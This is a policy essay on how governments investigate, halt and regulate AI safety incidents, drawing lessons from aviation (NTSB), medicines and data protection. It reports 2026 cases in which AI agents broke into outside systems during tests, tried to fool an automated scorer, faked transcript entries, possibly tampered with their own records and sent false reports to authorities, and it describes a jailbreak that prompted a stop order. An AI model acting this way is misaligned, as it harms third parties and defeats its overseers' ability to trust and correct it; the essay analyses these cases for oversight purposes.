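# How governments can respond to AI safety incidents, and how the same responses worked in aviation, medicines and data protection

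## What counts as an AI safety incident, and what a government can do about one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. For example, a chatbot's replies may contribute to a user's death, or a program working on its own may break into another company's computers. Some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. A government can respond by investigating the incident, ordering the product out of use, applying existing laws, making companies report incidents or disclose them to the public, demanding evidence of safety before release, changing who pays for the damage, or passing a new law. Officials have only a few years' experience of using these measures on AI, so they have to look for a longer record in older regulated fields, chiefly aviation, medicines and data protection.

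### The incidents that governments have responded to

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, which appeared publicly on the site. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

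Deaths linked to chatbots had drawn official attention earlier. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a role-play service. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued. How far a chatbot caused either death is disputed. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions.

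The incidents that came to light from July 2026 began inside the AI companies, with models that staff were testing or using for research tasks. Most involved agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, and they had broken into Hugging Face's live database to get the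 answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

That announcement prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of the runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The worst case exposed credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of one company's live data. In another, malicious code that a model had published ran on 15 real machines, including one that belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic sent out notifications on 27 July, and the two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the unauthorised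 access.

Anthropic regards these three cases as mainly an operational failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access when a misconfiguration meant that they did. Its later work complicates this judgement of its own conduct. In a September follow-up, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated copy of one of the scenarios. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". They did so only after stating that the setting was a simulation.

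The Australian case took about three months to become public. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates it to 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a government site for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information, though inquiries were continuing, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents later tabled in parliament, which show delays by both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, but the company did not email the government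 until 10 September. It used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where officials found the message a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. On 24 July, before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face breach, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government site five weeks earlier.

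In October Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). In July an Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*).

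### Incidents, near misses and frontier models

Whether all of these are "incidents" depends on the definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has written one that it hopes governments will share. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give it in full and compare it with its rivals. For the OECD an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

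- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The words "use" and "indirectly" make the definition broad. Grok's images count even though users typed the requests and the software worked as built. A suicide counts if a chatbot contributed to it, even if there were other causes. The definition sets no minimum severity, but it does require that harm has happened, which makes some of the 2026 cases hard to classify. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed look like a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Medicare breach could count as an incident or a near miss, because an intruder read non-public government files but nobody is known to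 have suffered as a result.

Other definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events as well as harmful ones. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, covering only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which New York's RAISE Act adopts. Most parts of that definition require harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

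Counting near misses gives a government earlier warning, because reports of harm cover only the failures that every safeguard missed. In one of Anthropic's three cases, the model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company. A register of harms would record only the break-in, which gives little idea of how widely the model was searching. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, part of a congressional inquiry, describes another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on an Anthropic model reportedly tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A regulator would want to know about the attempt even if it had failed completely.

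Counting near misses as incidents also makes the government depend more on companies, because harm usually has a victim who may complain, whereas often only the company's own logs show a near miss. Even victims can miss an incident. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and nor had Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Companies' automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

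Including near misses makes incident counts harder to interpret. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of them affected the same company, and another firm might have reported six. A rise in near-miss reports can mean that systems have become more dangerous or only that companies have started looking. Trivial cases also get counted. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The case is useful evidence of how agents find unintended shortcuts, but it's hard to see why it should be in the same category as a death.

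Several of the newer laws apply only to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models, which are expensive, general-purpose systems that can power many different applications. Its examples from March 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, were well behind the frontier by the time of the 2026 incidents, so a law needs a test that does not depend on a list of names. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of computation used in training. But a companion chatbot can do a lonely teenager great harm without being near the frontier, and a statute written only for frontier developers may not reach the company that runs it.

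### The options

The table lists the measures a government can take and gives approximate times. A stop order here means any order to withdraw, suspend, ground or block a product already in use. A consent order is a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties that the regulator can enforce.

| Option | What it changes | How fast it acts | Earlier case that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
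| Investigation | What officials and the public know about the cause | First facts in days or weeks, a full account in a year or more | Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 |
| Stop order | Whether people can go on using the product | Hours to days | Grounding of the 737 MAX, March 2019 |
| Enforcement of existing law | The company's conduct, through fines or a consent order | Months to years | The FTC's orders against Facebook, 2012 and 2019 |
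| Incident reporting | What the government hears about later incidents | Days per report, once the duty exists | NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation, since 1976 |
| Public disclosure | What users, victims and other companies know | Days to months after discovery | US data-breach notification laws, from 2003 |
| Pre-release approval | Which later products reach the market | Too late for the product that did the harm; can add months or years to each new one | US drug approval after the 1962 reform |
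| Liability | Who bears the cost of harm, and so how much care pays | Years | The 1994 US limit on suits against makers of older small aircraft |
| New legislation | The powers themselves | Usually a year or more, plus time to take effect | US reform of aircraft certification, 2020 |

A stop order is the fastest option, but it does not fit every incident. It suited Grok, a public product that was doing harm every day it stayed up. It would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved and had deactivated it by the time a government could have acted. Pre-release approval has a similar gap, because the models in the July cases did their damage during testing, when a company would still be gathering evidence for an approval.

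Reporting provides information from inside the company, but someone also needs the power to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues think that existing regulators could deal with some of what a reporting system uncovers, and that a review of their powers would show where new ones are needed. In practice, governments combine measures. Australia began a forensic investigation of the Medicare breach, set up a taskforce and had government agencies carry out a rapid review. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

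### Who holds the powers

In the United States, no single body holds these powers. The FTC can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, state attorneys general enforce state consumer law, and courts hear claims for damages. Congress has passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, and state laws do not cover a case like Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The same article describes a White House framework for overseeing the most powerful models, which had no process for public incident reporting in the version shown to industry in early August.

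Two months later, after the visa applications came to light, the administration hardened its position. The leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force whose co-chairs include the head of the FTC, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, which is a weaker basis for requiring disclosure than a statute, though a company that sells to the government or needs its goodwill may treat the two much the same.

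The European Union has more of the powers in written law, divided between Brussels and the member states. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities supervise products that contain AI and can order them off the market. Data protection authorities can stop a company from processing personal data. The Commission also supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which it used to open its Grok investigation.

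In Britain, Ofcom regulates online platforms and the Information Commissioner regulates the use of personal data, but there is no statute for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps. For example, companies have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also found no sufficient controls on what companies do with models before release, which is when the July incidents happened. The AI Security Institute has great expertise in testing models, but it is not a regulator and gets access to them before release only when companies agree. New powers would still have limited reach, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

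### Why aviation, medicines and data protection

AI's own record is too short to tell us, for example, whether mandatory reporting reduces harm, because the reporting laws are so new. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when the science is this immature, policymakers should draw on a wide range of evidence, including comparisons with earlier cases. Their own comparisons come from the internet, consumer products and energy.

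Aviation, medicines and data protection suit the narrower question of what to do after a failure, because between them governments have tried every option in the table, in some cases for decades and with measurable results. Aviation has independent crash investigators, a long practice of collecting reports of near misses, and a well-documented failure of delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own staff do part of the safety checking. Medicines regulators require companies to prove a drug in trials before selling it, then keep looking for side effects that the trials were too small to detect. But an aircraft type or a drug stays the same for years, while a company can replace an AI model in weeks. Data protection is closer to AI in this respect because it regulates software companies, including some that now build AI. It also deals with harm that victims often cannot see until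 the company discloses it.

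## Finding out what happened

In an official investigation, investigators preserve the evidence, get access to the people and systems involved, work out the causes, publish their findings, and press others to act on their recommendations. A company can do all of this itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic largely did so after the July incidents. But a company that investigates itself decides what evidence to keep, who gets access and what to publish, with lawsuits and regulators in mind.

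### Preserving the evidence

After a plane crash there is wreckage, and US rules oblige the operator to preserve it along with the records. An AI agent may leave only the records that someone arranged to keep. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the useful ones into three groups:

- activity logs, which cover the user's requests, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works);
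- system documentation, such as how the developer trained the model and what standing instructions it gave, together with access to the system itself;
- information about the tools the agent could use, such as a browser or a bank account.

Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The activity log shows which page the agent read and when its behaviour changed. The documentation shows whether the developer had built a filter for hidden instructions, and the tool records show why the agent was able to send the data. Without the log, an investigator knows only that the data was leaked, and can't tell whether the cause was an attack or a misunderstood request. Public incident databases often have this problem because developers rarely volunteer a model's chain of thought.

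Investigators can also fail to find the cause if they have only logs. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's tentative explanation that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have done harm in combination. An investigator could not discover that by reading conversations alone.

Evidence is sometimes lost in aviation too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event before anyone saved the audio. Boeing also could not produce records of staff removing and refitting the panel at the factory. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

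AI agents may also tamper with the record themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents coordinated during the break-in through an improvised message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. It also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, in which the command shown was not the one the computer had run. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. Even so, a retention rule for agents has to require companies to store logs where the agents cannot reach them, as well as specify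 how long to keep them.

American law so far does little to make companies keep logs. A company that expects a lawsuit must not destroy relevant evidence, but that duty does not require it to create a log. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), would instead give the federal standards agency a year to write guidelines that cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions.

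The EU's AI Act has firmer rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. These rules do not cover a research model that a laboratory is still testing in-house, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

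### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The President appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, so a company cannot simply decline to take part.

The NTSB cannot make rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. Congress took the NTSB out of that department in the 1970s because an investigator inside it would have had to judge its colleagues. The drawback is that the agency that understands a crash best can only recommend a remedy, but it also has no rules of its own to defend when a crash shows that the rules were bad.

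Congress also barred lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports, which contain its conclusions about cause, as evidence in damages suits. Lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports, so bereaved families get the facts but must find their own experts to argue about blame. In return, engineers and controllers have less reason to be guarded in interviews, and companies have less reason to dispute the wording of the conclusions.

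The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it cannot employ an expert on every aircraft. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose products or employees were involved, usually including the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, to lend technical staff. The FAA has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to. The parties help to gather and examine evidence and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis. A manufacturer that takes part can explain its design on the first day and start fixing a fault before the report comes out. However, it also has a great deal to lose if the investigation finds a fault in its product, and it knows which documents investigators could ask for.

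The investigation of TWA Flight 800 exposed that weakness. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. After four years the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank had been heating the fuel. Boeing had studied overheating in the centre tank of a military 747 in 1980, but investigators did not get the study until 1999. Boeing said the omission was inadvertent.

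Subpoena power was of little use here, because investigators can't demand a study that they don't know exists. The damage was limited because the NTSB had suspected the tank early and, by December 1996, had recommended ways to reduce flammable vapour. The missing study delayed the investigation and led to duplicated work more than it misled investigators. Investigators of an AI incident would be in a weaker position, because the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, whereas crash investigators have wreckage that the manufacturer does not control. A party system for AI would need serious penalties for withholding documents, and interviews with staff who could tell investigators what to ask for.

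### What happens to the recommendations

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March 2025, before finishing its investigation, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters off a nearby route while aircraft were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed. When the investigation ended a year after the crash, the NTSB put much of the responsibility on the FAA for placing the helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, a finding that would have been harder for an investigator inside the FAA to make.

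The investigation produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of published evidence, according to NTSB (2026), so anyone who doubts the conclusions can check them. Getting others to act on the recommendations has been harder. One concerns ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA has required aircraft to have ADS-B Out, which sends the broadcasts, in most controlled airspace since 2020, but it does not require ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn the pilots. In an NTSB simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

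The NTSB had called for ADS-B In before the crash. In February 2026 its members told the leaders of two House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act, a bill responding to the collision, in its existing form. One reason was that the bill would not require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The NTSB called this an attempt to water down its recommendations. Legislators and the FAA do have to consider the cost of refitting thousands of aircraft, which an investigator can largely leave aside.

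By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations over its history, a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone. The NTSB tracks each recommendation in public, and the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days, so a refusal is at least visible. But the figure counts a checklist change the same as a redesigned fuel tank, and it does not show how long the change took. The FAA did not order airlines to make centre fuel tanks less flammable until 2008, twelve years after TWA 800.

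### A review board without those powers

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to copy the NTSB for hacking. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and the technology industry. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

In its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had admitted to the board in November 2023 that its published explanation of how the hackers got in was inaccurate. It did not correct the explanation publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. So a reviewer with no legal powers can still get a company to correct a public statement, if the company is willing to keep talking to it.

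The board's bigger weakness was that it rested on an executive order, so its survival depended on the next administration. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, midway through an investigation into Chinese hacking, and the board has been empty since (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). When Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide in November 2026, Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem. A statute gives only partial protection. President Trump also removed the vice chairman of the NTSB, which is established by statute, in May 2025, but the NTSB still finished the Washington investigation.

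### Investigating by invitation at OpenAI

No official body was available to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside review. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

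Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, covering agents that had used the message board whether or not they showed such signs. The extra time let the reviewers correct mistakes. Until the last visit, for instance, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' joint projects, when it was the name of an agent.

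The review changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The first explanation might lead someone to guard the answers better. The second suggests a more serious problem, because the agents were working hard to make cheating look legitimate.

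OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test, and OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The reviewers also had no remit to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were any good. A government would most want answers to those questions before letting similar research continue.

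The reviewers also had limited access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises proposals METR made shortly before the review. METR said investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the reviewers spoke to nine researchers in some depth and saw most of the relevant transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems themselves.

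The material they did get was still far too much for three people to read, so they handed most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the results but was not confident that it would have caught any. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

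OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, except the broad scope and terms of the review. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. I see no reason in the report to doubt this, but I find a footnote more worrying than the redactions.

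METR writes that it was aware a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with subpoena power would not have this concern, because it would not depend on developers' invitations.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argued in the Guardian that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*). As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents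 and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met and would limit it to that incident. The law would shield certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

A bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, would create something similar for hacking. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board with subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic experts. The board would cover near misses and would not assign legal fault. But its reviews would be limited to attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure is debatable, and a teenager's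 death after months of talking to a chatbot would not be covered.

In November, after a run of technology outages, a bipartisan bill proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Support from both parties may help such a board outlast a change of administration. The Cyber Safety Review Board's history suggests that any such bill should also be judged on whether the board can compel evidence and whether a president can suddenly dismiss all its members.

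Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The NTSB spends roughly $140 million a year across all forms of transport, and an AI board that took only serious cases could be much smaller. But METR used $400,000 of computing for six days' work, which suggests that each case would be expensive. An investigation would also burden the company, whose best-informed staff would be answering questions while still trying to contain the incident.

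Publishing a full account of an AI incident can reveal how a company trains its models, or give other people a working method of attack. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles a similar conflict by letting investigators see more than they may publish. They can listen to cockpit recordings, for example, but the law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise examine chains of thought and training data without publishing them in full. Outsiders would then be less able to check the board's reasoning, so its independence would matter more.

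The most serious difficulty may be a shortage of experts. Many of the people who can interpret these systems work for the developers, at salaries a government agency would struggle to match. A board could borrow them through a party system, with the risk that the TWA 800 investigation exposed, or hire a body like METR, which says that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It would probably need some permanent technical staff of its own, at least to recognize when a borrowed expert was leaving something out.

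Some Republicans object to new regulation on different grounds. As House Democrats prepared to investigate AI companies in December, Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A board that assigns no fault would not address that complaint, though prosecutors and regulators could use the facts it published.

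## Ordering a product withdrawn, suspended or blocked

An investigation takes at least weeks, and people may keep using a dangerous product in the meantime. A government that issues a stop order therefore acts before anyone fully understands the cause. It must decide how much evidence it needs, which users or functions the order covers, when to hear the company's side, and what the company must do to get the order lifted.

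These choices affect one another. Acting on thin evidence is easier to justify if the order is narrow or the company can challenge it within days. US courts generally expect an agency to hear a company before taking away something valuable, but in an emergency they let the agency act first if a hearing follows promptly. How long an order lasts depends largely on the conditions for lifting it, since a company can't fix a fault it hasn't been told about.

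### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a summary in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

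At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable, but its effect was to withdraw a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

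Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when the government allowed a set of US organisations to use it again. It had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials could vet a short list of organisations, which they could not do with the general public. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security.

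Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Fortune (2026) saw these promises as an attempt to avoid more release delays. Anthropic describes them as partly existing work and partly its own new proposals, but they go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. A company whose newest product is suspended cannot easily refuse such requests, so there is a good case for an agency to state its conditions when it issues the order.

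The government stated its condition only loosely. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so Fable could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No US statute requires a company to get approval for an AI model, but Anthropic had in effect needed it.

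### Whether the order was lawful, and whether it was wise

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Commerce's regulations under it. Those regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

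How well the law fits depends on what Commerce was trying to control. It fits a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, most clearly because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But Fable's users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some needed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce could also argue that dangerous outputs are controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use items such as hacking tools.

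A ban on all foreign use is much harder to justify. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to stop dangerous outputs.

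Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented. It also pointed out that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce could have answered much of this criticism by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. A court would have been of limited help to the company, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. That left the company to make its case in whatever meetings officials agreed to hold.

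Still, the security case had some basis. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable was the same model with safeguards added, so anyone who got past all of the safeguards would have had that ability. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something that worked as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. If he was right, officials had already tried a milder measure. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic on talks held after the government had told the company that controls were coming. According to the source, Anthropic argued in those talks that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems.

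The published technical evidence supports Anthropic's position, though most of it comes from the company. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government has not published a rebuttal. Judging by the public evidence, Amazon's findings justified an urgent demand for a fix but were a poor reason to withdraw the model worldwide.

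One problem was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should step in. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a severity score with four parts: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill a user needs to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. Regulators should be wary of a scale that companies write to judge their own products, but with even a rough one, both sides would have had to say what they disagreed about.

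The scope of the order also harmed organisations in allied countries that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. They lost access because of a jailbreak in a different version of the model. Just Security points out that a week earlier, a presidential memorandum had directed US national security agencies to make sure that no vendor could disable the AI systems they depended on. The order showed allies that the United States could disable AI systems that they depended on.

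### ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in Asia and Cruise in California

Italy's data protection authority had got a similar result with a narrower legal power. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited a recent leak of users' chat titles and payment details, doubts about whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of any check on children's ages. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The regulator heard OpenAI's side by video call a few days after the order.

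On 12 April the regulator published a list of requirements with deadlines. Most were due by 30 April, including a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI had until September to introduce full age verification. It met enough of the requirements to reopen ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. Allowing more time for the harder fixes made the suspension much shorter, but it also let children use the service for months before the full age checks were due.

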